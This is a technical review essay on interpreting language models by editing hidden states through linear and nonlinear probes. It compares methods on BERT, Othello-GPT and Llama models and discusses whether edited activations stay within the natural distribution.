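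The gradient edit also worked before anyone knew the right labels. The nonlinear probe compensated for the mismatch between the researchers' labels and the network's encoding of the board, so they could test whether the network used the board without first knowing that encoding. A linear edit with the labels black and white would probably have failed, and they might have concluded that the network didn't use the board. But they couldn't tell from the gradient edit's success which features it had changed.

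Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg caution that whether a representation is linear depends on how one defines the feature. They imagine a network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

The tile example has the same ambiguity, because multiplying either absolute or relative colour by turn gives the other. If a network stored black and white directly, researchers would need a nonlinear probe to read "mine" and "yours". For Othello-GPT, "mine" and "yours" are the better labels because they also fit the rules for legal moves and the behaviour of the attention heads, which is a stronger reason than high probe accuracy alone.

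Even an accurate linear probe may give an incomplete description of how the network represents the board. The standard probe learns a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of tile and content. Lee and colleagues built all 192 directions from 64 tile vectors and three content vectors, and their probe still reached 99% accuracy with little more than half as many weights. About 60% of the tile vectors' nearest neighbours were vectors for adjacent tiles on the board, a pattern the standard probe doesn't make explicit. They don't claim that the network itself constructs its board representation this way.

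### Editing in learned coordinates

Some properties may have no suitable linear reading under any natural label. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of the days of the week, which language models can represent as points around a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday then has a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so adding the same vector cannot advance every day by one.

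Kim starts by rewriting addition as a change of coordinates. A matrix W rotates the hidden state so that the feature lies along the first coordinate. The edit adds α to that coordinate and rotates the result back:

x′ = W⁻¹(W x + α e₁)

Here e₁ has a 1 in the first position and 0 elsewhere. The generalisation replaces the rotation with an invertible nonlinear map f:

x′ = f⁻¹(f(x) + α e₁)

The researchers again change coordinates, edit one coordinate, and map the result back. If f is linear, the formula reduces to the earlier kind of edit.

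For the made-up tile, a suitable map is f(a, b) = (a·b, a), which is invertible as long as a isn't zero. The first new coordinate is the disc's absolute colour and the second is the turn. The state (1, 1.5), a black disc on Black's turn, becomes (1.5, 1) in the new coordinates. Adding −3 to the first coordinate gives (−1.5, 1), which maps back to (1, −1.5). The disc is now white and it is still Black's turn.

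On White's turn, a black disc might have the state (−1, −1.5), which the same edit changes to (−1, 1.5). The edit therefore lowers b in one case and raises it in the other, which adding a fixed vector cannot do. The map also determines what the edit preserves. With f(a, b) = (a·b, b) instead, the edit would preserve ownership and change the turn. In a gradient edit, what is preserved depends on the starting point.

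In practice f is an invertible neural network, and Kim trains it with interchange interventions. Each training example pairs an input that has the feature with one that lacks it. The language model computes a hidden state for each, and f converts both to the new coordinates. The edit copies the first coordinate from the input with the feature to the input without it and maps the result back to a hidden state, and the language model continues from there. Training adjusts only f, until the output or the later hidden states show the feature.

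In a test of whether chat models refuse requests, these edits were about as effective as linear ones while changing the hidden states far less.

Because Kim's map is trained on the effects of its own edits, a changed output is weaker evidence about how the network normally works than it would be after an edit through an ordinary probe. An ordinary probe is trained only to read the property, so the network's response to an edit is a separate test. Testing Kim's map on new inputs shows whether the effects of its edits generalise, but a flexible map might still produce the right behaviour through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

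## How completely and how selectively each kind of edit works

An edit may leave a second copy of the property unchanged, as the early edits to BERT apparently did. It may also alter something else, such as the number of another noun, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the property the researchers were testing.

### Why probes use correlated properties

A probe is trained to predict its labels, so it will use a property correlated with them if that improves its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use such a property even when it adds no accuracy.

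For example, suppose a hidden state has one coordinate, s, for the number of the subject and another, d, for the number of a second noun. Positive values mean plural. The training data contain four states, written (s, d):

- plural subject: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- singular subject: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

The sign of s classifies all four states correctly. But the proof concerns linear probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Under mild conditions, long training with cross-entropy approaches the same solution. If the probe reads only s, the nearest states are 1 away from the boundary. A probe that reads s + d also classifies all four correctly, and every state is √2 (about 1.41) away, so training favours s + d. For this to happen, the second noun only has to match the subject in the states closest to the boundary, here (1, 1) and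 (−1, −1).

An edit through this probe moves both coordinates by the same amount. From (1, 1), the edit towards "singular" crosses the boundary at (0, 0), and just beyond it both nouns have become singular, so the edit changes too much. From (3, −1), it crosses at (2, −2), where the probe's output switches to "singular" although s is still clearly plural, so the edit changes too little. Dropout, which Tucker and colleagues used to make probes use every copy of a property, could make both errors worse, because it also encourages probes to use correlated properties.

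Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences for INLP, the method that repeatedly projects out whatever a linear classifier can read. In one test, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "nobody" and "never" are common in contradictions, so they chose negation as the property to remove. They trained the model only on examples with the same value for negation, so that negation could not help it detect contradictions. Removing negation should therefore have made no difference. But if negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, enough rounds of projection reduced the model's accuracy to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the model used negation.

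Stopping INLP early can also do harm. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and INLP was meant to remove sentence length. At one level of correlation between the two properties, the classifier had come to depend on length by the time accuracy began to fall, and changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The first projections had mixed the two properties.

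Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on probes will fail in similar ways. They tested INLP and a form of adversarial training, both of which remove a property. Canby and colleagues object that these tests don't show how well edits work when they change a property to a new value, and they designed measurements that apply to both kinds of edit.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

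The probe that guides an edit can't judge it fairly, because the edit continues until that probe gives the desired answer. Canby and colleagues therefore train separate *validation probes*, one for the targeted property and one for each property that should stay the same. They compare the probes' outputs using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

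TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

*Completeness* measures how close the targeted property comes to its target value:

completeness = 1 − TV(p_after, target)

Here p_after is the validation probe's output for the edited state, and "target" gives the target value a probability of 100%. Completeness is then simply the probability that the validation probe assigns to the target value. If the edit is meant to remove a property with k possible values, the ideal output gives each value the same probability, and the formula becomes

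completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · TV(p_after, uniform)

*Selectivity* measures how little the edit changes another property:

selectivity = 1 − TV(q_after, q_before)/m

The distributions q_before and q_after come from the validation probe for that other property. The number m, the largest distance from q_before that any edit could produce, keeps the score between 0 and 1. For a property with two values, m is the larger of the two original probabilities.

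Canby and colleagues average each score over the test set. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity/(completeness + selectivity)

In an invented example, an edit is meant to make the subject of "The boy with the keys ___ the door" plural. After the edit, the validation probe for the subject gives "plural" a probability of 90%, so completeness is 0.90. The second validation probe reads the number of "keys", and its probability for "plural" falls from 80% before the edit to 50% after it. The distance is 0.30 and m is 0.80, so selectivity is 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 0.625. Reliability is 2 · 0.90 · 0.625/1.525 = 0.74.

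Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low when either one is low. For example, an edit that changes nothing has a perfect selectivity of 1. If the subject probe gave "plural" a probability of 3% to begin with, completeness would be 0.03 and reliability 0.06. An ordinary average would be 0.52, which is far too high for an edit that does nothing.

### Six edits in BERT's final layer

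Canby and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences in which BERT has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Each edit was meant to change the subject's number while preserving the number of any distractor, a noun such as "keys" that comes just before the verb but isn't its subject. Only about 17% of the sentences had a distractor, so the rest were used only to measure completeness.

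The probes behind the edits were trained on 40% of the data and the validation probes on another 40%, and the remaining 20% was used for testing. The validation probes' data was balanced so that the grammatical numbers of the subject and the distractor were independent, which keeps these probes from using one noun as a clue to the other. The data for the edits kept the correlation between the two, because researchers often can't remove it in practice. In the final layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number correctly 99.4% of the time and the distractor's 88.4% of the time.

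Every method has a setting for its strength: the limit ε for the gradient edits FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, the multiplier α for AlterRep, and the number of erased dimensions for INLP and R-LACE. Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. The table gives the scores at each method's most reliable setting:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear, new value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
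| FGSM (gradient, new value) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack (gradient, new value) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD (gradient, new value) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP (linear, removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE (linear, removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient edits have very low selectivity, averaging 0.40 or less. If an edit completely erased the distractor's number, the validation probe would give each value 50%, and the sentence would still score at least 0.5. An average of 0.40 or less therefore means that at least a fifth of the sentences with distractors scored below 0.5. In those sentences, the edit either reversed the probe's answer or turned an uncertain answer into a confident one.

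FGSM's edits may be much less selective than AlterRep's because FGSM moves almost every coordinate by the full ε, whereas AlterRep changes the state only along a few directions. The correlation between subject and distractor number that concerned Kumar and colleagues is probably not the main reason. It was fairly weak, with plural distractors after about 29% of plural subjects and 14% of singular ones, and AlterRep's classifiers learned from the same sentences.

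INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, but INLP's completeness is 0.33 and AlterRep's is 1.00. Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is the idea of removal itself. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives an ordinary sentence, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so validation probes are never trained on anything like the state that INLP aims for. A simpler explanation is that INLP guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover the property, and the validation probes here were MLPs. With linear validation probes, INLP and R-LACE scored higher on completeness but lower on selectivity. Better removal methods may also narrow the gap. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that INLP makes random changes to hidden states and that mean projection and LEACE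 are more targeted.

Canby and colleagues also passed the edited final-layer states to BERT's output step. Without an edit, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. With AlterRep, accuracy fell almost to zero at most settings. If the edit had only damaged the states, accuracy would have been about 50%, the level expected from guessing, so the edit must have made BERT choose the verb form that agrees with the new grammatical number. Gradient edits could have as large an effect, but only when ε was above the value at which they were most reliable.

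### The reversal in earlier layers

In layers 1 to 9 of BERT's 12 layers, all three gradient edits were more reliable than AlterRep, which was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD at layer 4 had the best scores of any method at any layer.

Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT represents grammatical number nonlinearly in its early and middle layers and more linearly near the output. If so, a nonlinear edit in the last layers is more flexible than it needs to be, and the extra flexibility may let it change other properties too.

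The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because AlterRep and the gradient edits differ both in the probe and in how they move the hidden state. Running the same gradient edits through a linear probe would separate the effect of the probe from that of the gradient search. Davies and colleagues had proposed such a comparison, but Canby and colleagues used only MLP probes for their gradient edits.

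AlterRep's advantage in late layers may also not be robust, since it shrank when Canby and colleagues used linear validation probes. In a summary of the version they published in December 2025, they call nonlinear edits "almost always more reliable" than linear ones. In both accounts, gradient edits do better in most layers.

However, they measured the effect on BERT's verbs only for edits in the final layer. An edit in an earlier layer could score well with a validation probe at that layer and still have little effect on the output, because later layers can restore the old value, as happened in Othello-GPT.

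The study tested one small model on one task, and selectivity here means only that the distractor's number stayed the same. An edit that scrambled the sentence's tense or topic could still get a perfect score, so the scores are better for comparing edits than for showing that any one edit changes only what it was meant to change.

### Fourteen relations between words

Low selectivity makes an earlier result harder to interpret. Davies and colleagues used gradient edits to study how BERT and RoBERTa fill blanks in sentences such as "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light". The answer, "device", depends on the relation between a thing and its category, and the other 13 tasks involved different relations, such as the one between a thing and its use.

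For each task, the researchers edited the hidden state to remove each of the 14 relations in turn. They then averaged 14 numbers, one per relation, to get a "competence" score. For the relation the task depends on, the number was the share of the model's top answers that changed. For each of the other 13 relations, it was the share that stayed the same.

With FGSM, BERT scored 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334, although the two models were almost equally accurate. BERT scored higher on 12 of the 14 tasks. Davies and colleagues conclude that both models partly rely on irrelevant associations between words, which could explain why small changes in wording often alter their answers.

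They point out that a model would score only 1/14 (0.07) if its answers always changed. By the same formula, a model whose answers never changed would score 13/14 (0.93). BERT's score implies that, on average, at most 41% of its top answers survived an edit to an irrelevant relation. Either BERT uses those relations, or the edits changed other things as well. The second explanation is plausible, because Canby and colleagues later measured a selectivity of only 0.40 for FGSM edits of nearly the same size in BERT's final layer. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that gradient edits offer no theoretical guarantee against such side effects.

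### Following the output instead of a probe

Khorasani and colleagues avoid such problems by using the model's output instead of a probe, as mentioned earlier. To change "is" to "are", they increase the margin

margin(x) = score("are", x) − score("is", x)

They edit the final layer, where each score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. The gradient of the margin is then w_are − w_is, the difference between the two words' weight vectors, wherever the hidden state is. Their 30 steps of size 1 amount to

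x′ = x + 30(w_are − w_is)

In the final layer, this gradient edit is therefore a form of linear addition, with a separate direction for each pair of words. In earlier layers, the gradient would depend on the hidden state.

The second term of the margin matters because a step that raises the score of "are" may raise the score of "is" even more. When the researchers left that term out, completeness fell from 0.94 to 0.74, while selectivity stayed at 0.81.

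They used the same agreement corpus and the same measures as Canby and colleagues, but with left-to-right language models. For Llama-3-8B, the scores were as follows:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output margin | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| PGD through a probe | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| FGSM through a probe | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

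This agrees with the finding that AlterRep beats probe gradients in BERT's final layer. But the much smaller Pythia-70M gave a different result. The output-margin edit still led with 0.89, but FGSM scored 0.61 and AlterRep only 0.49. (For PGD, the paper gives 0.61 in one table and 0.47 in another.)

The comparison may understate how well probe gradients work, because Khorasani and colleagues list only three values of ε (0.5, 1 and 10). Canby and colleagues tried 29 values and found that reliability depended strongly on the choice.

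Probe gradients did better on some other grammatical tasks. The largest difference was on a task about subjects in filler-gap sentences, in which a word like "what" stands in for a missing phrase, as in "what the boy saw". On Llama-3-8B, FGSM scored 0.96 and PGD 0.95, compared with 0.68 for AlterRep and 0.63 for the output-margin edit. FGSM also led on a second filler-gap task (1.00 against 0.91), on a task about subordinate clauses (0.97 against 0.95) and, very narrowly, on cleft sentences such as "It was the boy who left". These advantages didn't appear on Pythia-70M, where, for example, the output-margin edit scored 1.00 on the filler-gap subject task and FGSM scored 0.51.

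Many of the scores on these tasks are perfect, but they are weaker evidence of selectivity than they appear. The property to preserve was the type of the most recent preposition near the verb. On several tasks, all four edits had a selectivity of exactly 1, probably because the test sentences hardly varied in their prepositions and the validation probe had almost nothing to detect.

### Why an edit to the output can't test what the model uses

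Even if an edit is highly reliable, the earlier objection still applies that a changed verb proves little when researchers choose the edit to change the verb. For example, a model's final hidden state might have one coordinate for the subject's number and another for the model's preferred verb form, which the model copies from the nearest noun, ignoring the subject. The output-margin edit changes the verb coordinate, so "is" becomes "are". The edit would have the same effect in a model that worked out the verb from the subject, so the result doesn't show which kind of model was edited.

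An edit to an earlier layer, before the verb has been chosen, could distinguish the two models if it used a probe that reads only the subject coordinate. The edit would change the verb in the second model but not in the first.

Khorasani and colleagues judge their edits with validation probes instead of the output, which avoids circular reasoning. They show that when an edit pushes a final-layer state towards "are", a validation probe usually also classifies the subject as plural. But the probe can infer this from the preferred verb form, since plural subjects almost always come with plural verbs. Balancing subjects against distractors doesn't remove this correlation.

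None of this matters if the aim is to control the model. Khorasani and colleagues extended their method to edit text by looking several words ahead. When they asked for "were" instead of "was" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", the model also changed "he" to "we". It didn't always make the earlier words fit, and in another example it wrote "the boy with the red shirt took her own bag".

### Steering chat models through a nonlinear classifier

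*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient edits to steer the tone and debating style of chat models. Its method, K-Steering, trains one MLP to recognise several attributes, such as an empathetic or an expert tone, from a hidden state. As the model generates text, a gradient step on the hidden state raises the MLP's scores for the wanted attributes and lowers them for the unwanted ones.

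The main linear alternative was contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a vector equal to the average difference between hidden states from responses with an attribute and responses without it. To edit several attributes at once, the researchers averaged their vectors. For each method separately, they searched for the greatest strength at which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, still judged the text coherent, which makes the comparison fairer.

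A separate classifier on the final layer, much like a validation probe, measured how far the steering raised the probability of the wanted attributes. Each entry below gives K-Steering first and CAA second:

| Dataset and model | One attribute | Two attributes | Three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, OLMo-2-7B | 0.37 / 0.11 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.09 / 0.04 |
| Tones, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.07 / 0.00 |
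| Tones, Mistral-7B | 0.46 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.07 / 0.03 |
| Debating styles, OLMo-2-7B | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.04 |
| Debating styles, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 / 0.02 | 0.25 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.08 |

K-Steering did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. (The paper's text omits the exception, Mistral with two tones.) Its advantage was less clear in the generated text. For each comparison, the researchers took the combination of attributes on which the classifier's scores differed most and asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the outputs. K-Steering was rated higher in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and in four of the 15 the ratings differed by only 0.01.

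The researchers also tested for side effects on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. CAA lowered average accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, while K-Steering left it unchanged to three decimal places in all six settings. K-Steering may be more selective, but accuracy this stable could also mean that its edits hardly affected the model on these questions. To tell which, the researchers would need to check how strongly each method changed the tone of the same answers.

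K-Steering's advantage disappeared when every layer of Llama-3.2-3B was steered at once. Of six pairs of debating styles, each method won two and they tied on the other two, mostly with scores near 0.8. K-Steering also takes far more computation than adding a stored vector, because it runs the MLP forwards and backwards at every step. Taking several small steps often improved the results, but several large ones soon made the text incoherent.

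## Whether edited states stay within the natural activation distribution

A layer's natural activation distribution is the distribution of hidden states it produces on ordinary inputs. Later layers were trained only on states from this distribution, so an edited state outside it may cause computations that never occur in normal use.

### Unusual boards, large changes and unnatural states

Legal play never produces Li and colleagues' unreachable boards, but the edited hidden states may still lie close to natural ones. If each tile has its own directions in the hidden state, as the linear probes suggest, an unreachable board is only a new combination of ordinary tile values. The low error rates on these boards are consistent with this, but they don't measure how far the edited states are from natural ones.

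An edit towards a reachable board can also produce an unnatural state, because the gradient steps optimize only for the probe's output. Li and colleagues leave the hidden states of earlier moves unchanged, so even if each state is natural on its own, no game produces the edited state together with the earlier ones.

We also can't tell from a limit on an edit's size whether the edited state stays within the natural distribution. The gradient edits that Canby and colleagues found most reliable in BERT's final layer could change each coordinate by up to 0.112. If all 768 coordinates change by that much, the state moves a straight-line distance of 0.112 × √768 = 3.10. FGSM comes close to this. Whether 3.10 is large depends on how long BERT's hidden states are and how much they vary, and Canby and colleagues report neither.

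The direction of the change can matter more than its length. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The shifts (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have length 1.41, and both change each coordinate by 1. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account:

d = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

Here δ is the shift and Σ is the covariance matrix of the natural states. The states have a variance of 1.95 in the direction of (1, 1) and only 0.05 in the direction of (1, −1), so the distances are

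- for (1, 1): √(2/1.95) = 1.01
- for (1, −1): √(2/0.05) = 6.32

If natural states follow a normal distribution and the edit starts from their average, about 60% of them lie farther from that average than the first edited state, and about two in a billion lie farther from it than the second.

The Mahalanobis distance can also miss unnatural states. For example, when the days of the week lie around a circle, the centre has a distance of zero, although no natural state lies there.

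Cruder checks miss more edits that push states outside the natural distribution. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared edited with unedited hidden states in the language model Gemma 3. After three kinds of edit, the cosine similarity was above 0.99 and the ratio of lengths was between 0.91 and 1.10. For pairs of natural states, the middle 90% of values ran from 0.997 to 1.000 for the cosine and from 0.90 to 1.11 for the ratio. The paper concludes that the edits stayed within the natural distribution. But a cosine of 0.992 would be above 0.99 and still fall outside the natural range. Natural states this similar must also share a large component, which keeps the cosine high after a small edit in any direction.

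### Three common interventions

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested whether popular interventions leave the natural distribution. They presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026. The interventions were:

- adding the average difference between the hidden states of two conditions, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct
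- replacing hidden states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them, in the same model
- Boundless DAS, in a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in the hidden state such that copying the components along them from one input to another changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. The "boundless" version also learns how many directions to use.

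Their main measure was the *earth mover's distance*, roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to form another. They matched each edited state with a natural state that had the properties the edit should have produced. They then measured the distance between the cloud of edited states and the cloud of natural ones, using the distance between natural samples as a baseline. The distance exceeded this baseline for all three interventions. The paper plots the distances without stating their values, so it shows that divergence is common but gives little idea of how severe it is.

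Grant and colleagues also used several local measures. One is the edited state's distance from a flat surface fitted to neighbouring natural states. Another estimates the density of natural states around the edited state.

Combining coordinates from different real hidden states can produce a state outside the natural distribution. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it lies r√2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape in which this never happens is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

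### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Leaving the distribution does not by itself invalidate an experiment. Grant and colleagues consider a divergence v harmless to a claim about the output if

f(x + v) = f(x)

for every relevant hidden state x, where f is the rest of the network. This holds if the next weight matrix turns v into zero. It can also hold if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, and the edit gives that coordinate an unusual size but the right sign. The verdict depends on the claim, because a change that never reaches the output may still alter a layer in between, and so mislead someone who is studying that layer.

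Divergence is pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states in that context but affects the output after the edit. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with four inputs and three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The edit adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B states:

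| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits produce the expected answer. For the first B state, however, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural state activates.

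As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited states to the nearest point between the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are then inactive and the network outputs B again. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the original effect. But the network never produces this midpoint either, and it outputs B there even though the point lies halfway between two A states. The check may have failed because the midpoint is a poor stand-in for a natural A state.

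An edit can also cause a *dormant behavioural change*, which appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the output also depends on a context value c, and there is a third answer, C. The first edited state gives A when c is below 0.75, but it gives C when c is between 0.75 and 1, which no unedited state does in that range. An experimenter who tested only values of c below 0.75 would miss this change.

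Grant and colleagues propose a practical test for whether an edited state's divergence from natural states is harmless. They project the edited state onto a surface fitted to its natural neighbours and take the difference between the state and its projection as the divergence. They then add this difference to many natural states, and count the divergence as harmless if the output hardly changes for any of them. They acknowledge that the test is approximate and can miss dormant changes.

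### Dormant pathways and the dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had earlier described how an edit can activate a pathway that is normally dormant. They studied subspace patching, an interchange intervention that replaces only the hidden state's component along one direction v of length 1:

x′ = x + (v·x_source − v·x) v

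Their toy network turns a number n into the hidden state (n, 0, n) and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals n. The first coordinate, h₁, varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second, h₂, could change the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third, h₃.

Suppose the network receives 1, and a researcher patches in the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on 5. The original state (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the difference in h₁ between the two runs makes h₂ nonzero, while h₃ stays at 1. This can make it look as if the patch has found where the network stores its input. The edit is also of ordinary size, since it moves the state along that direction exactly as far as the two real states differ along it.

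Patching h₃ alone produces the state (1, 0, 5) and the same output. The unpatched network never produces this state either, because its h₁ and h₃ are always equal. In Grant and colleagues' terms, this mismatch is harmless to a claim about the output because h₁ doesn't affect the output. Both patches therefore produce states outside the natural distribution, but only the first depends on a dormant pathway.

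Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In a typical test, a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off just as John hands something to someone, and the model correctly continues with "Mary". They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. One search covered the hidden units of an MLP layer that, according to earlier research, contributes little to this task. The other covered the residual stream. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, where anything above 100% reverses the preference:

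| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the MLP layer's output weights ignore, most of the patch's effect in that layer vanished. Removing an ignored part should make no difference, unless that part works as h₁ does in the toy network. In the residual stream, the removal changed little, and they consider patches there less prone to the problem. That is mildly reassuring for gradient edits, which usually change the residual stream.

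*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and treats such cases as facts about how networks distribute information. It also argues that the test would reject good explanations. In the toy network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1). Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

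This counterexample works only if the shortened direction isn't rescaled. Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a direction of length 1, and after rescaling, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. The rescaled test doesn't detect the misleading direction either. Without its null-space part, (1, 1, 0) also points along (0, 2, 1), so patching along it gives 5 as well. The test can't distinguish the two directions because the toy network has only one output.

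Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the GPT-2 experiment is that the MLP patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three with an effect of this size would reliably change it.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a way to judge such cases by comparing a learned direction with a patch of the whole state, which involves no training and transfers only what the network computed for the other input. The paper proves that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the network responds roughly linearly. If that holds for the GPT-2 example, the rest of the MLP state moves the preference back by about 55 percentage points.

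The training objective can make an edit change the output more than swapping the entire input does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction that DAS learned just before the output moved the model's answer on film reviews three times as far as the swap did. DAS normally rewards larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the swap's effect, most of the excess disappeared, and they repeated this result across fourteen models. An ordinary probe isn't trained to affect the output, so edits made through one shouldn't have inflated effects for this reason. A long gradient edit could still overshoot, and comparing it with a whole-state patch would help reveal this.

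### Edits through nonlinear probes

A short literature search found no study that measures how far gradient edits through nonlinear probes move hidden states from the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues did not test such edits. Canby and colleagues did, but their completeness and selectivity scores do not measure this divergence and may be affected by it. As with edits that remove a property, validation probes are trained only on natural states, so their predictions on very different states are less trustworthy.

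The way probes learn gives some reason to expect edited states to diverge from natural ones. Suppose researchers train a nonlinear probe on hidden states in which one coordinate is always zero, like h₂ in the toy network. The gradient for each weight on that coordinate is proportional to the coordinate's value, so training leaves these weights at their random starting values (unless weight decay shrinks them). This doesn't affect the probe's accuracy, but a gradient edit also depends on these weights, so it pushes h₂ away from zero in an arbitrary direction. That may activate whatever depends on h₂. A weaker version of this probably happens in directions where natural states hardly vary.

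Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) provide the closest evidence in *MANCE*. They erase properties such as gender from language models' hidden states by following the gradient of an MLP probe. At each step, they find the nearest natural states and the main directions in which those states vary, and keep only the part of the gradient along those directions. They also limit each step to a tenth of the average distance to those states. For comparison, they ran a version without these constraints, starting from the same linear erasure.

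Erasing one property often damages another, so constrained and unconstrained edits were compared at fixed limits on how far the accuracy of a probe for a second property could fall. At a limit of 3 percentage points, a new MLP probe for the erased property did no better on average than always guessing the most common value after constrained edits, but 9.8 points better after unconstrained edits. Constrained edits stayed within the limit in 37 of 39 settings, and unconstrained edits in 30.

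This suggests that the raw gradient of a nonlinear probe points partly in directions that damage other information. But the unconstrained version lacks both the projection and the individual step limits, so part of the difference may come from badly chosen step sizes. Avitan and colleagues judged the edits by the information probes could recover, so their results don't show how close the edited states were to natural ones. Their method takes 60 steps, which can move a state a long way even if each step is short.

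### Ways to keep edits natural

A size limit is the easiest safeguard to add, and Canby and colleagues' results support it to some extent, since larger limits generally made edits less selective. But it treats the shifts (1, 1) and (1, −1) alike. A density penalty can tell them apart. For a gradient edit, the loss could become

L = L(p(x), target) + β · d(x)²

where d(x) is the Mahalanobis distance from the average natural state. In the earlier example, this penalty pulls the state back 39 times as strongly along (1, −1) as along (1, 1). *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) uses a related idea to improve a model's answers. It trains an edit to bring hidden states close to an ellipsoid that represents the states of desirable answers. This edit doesn't use a probe, so it provides no direct evidence about adding a penalty to a probe's loss.

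**The counterfactual latent loss.** Grant and colleagues pull each edited state towards natural states with the intended properties. They average such states to get a target, h_CL, and add a term to the DAS loss:

L_CL = ½‖x′ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(x′, h_CL)

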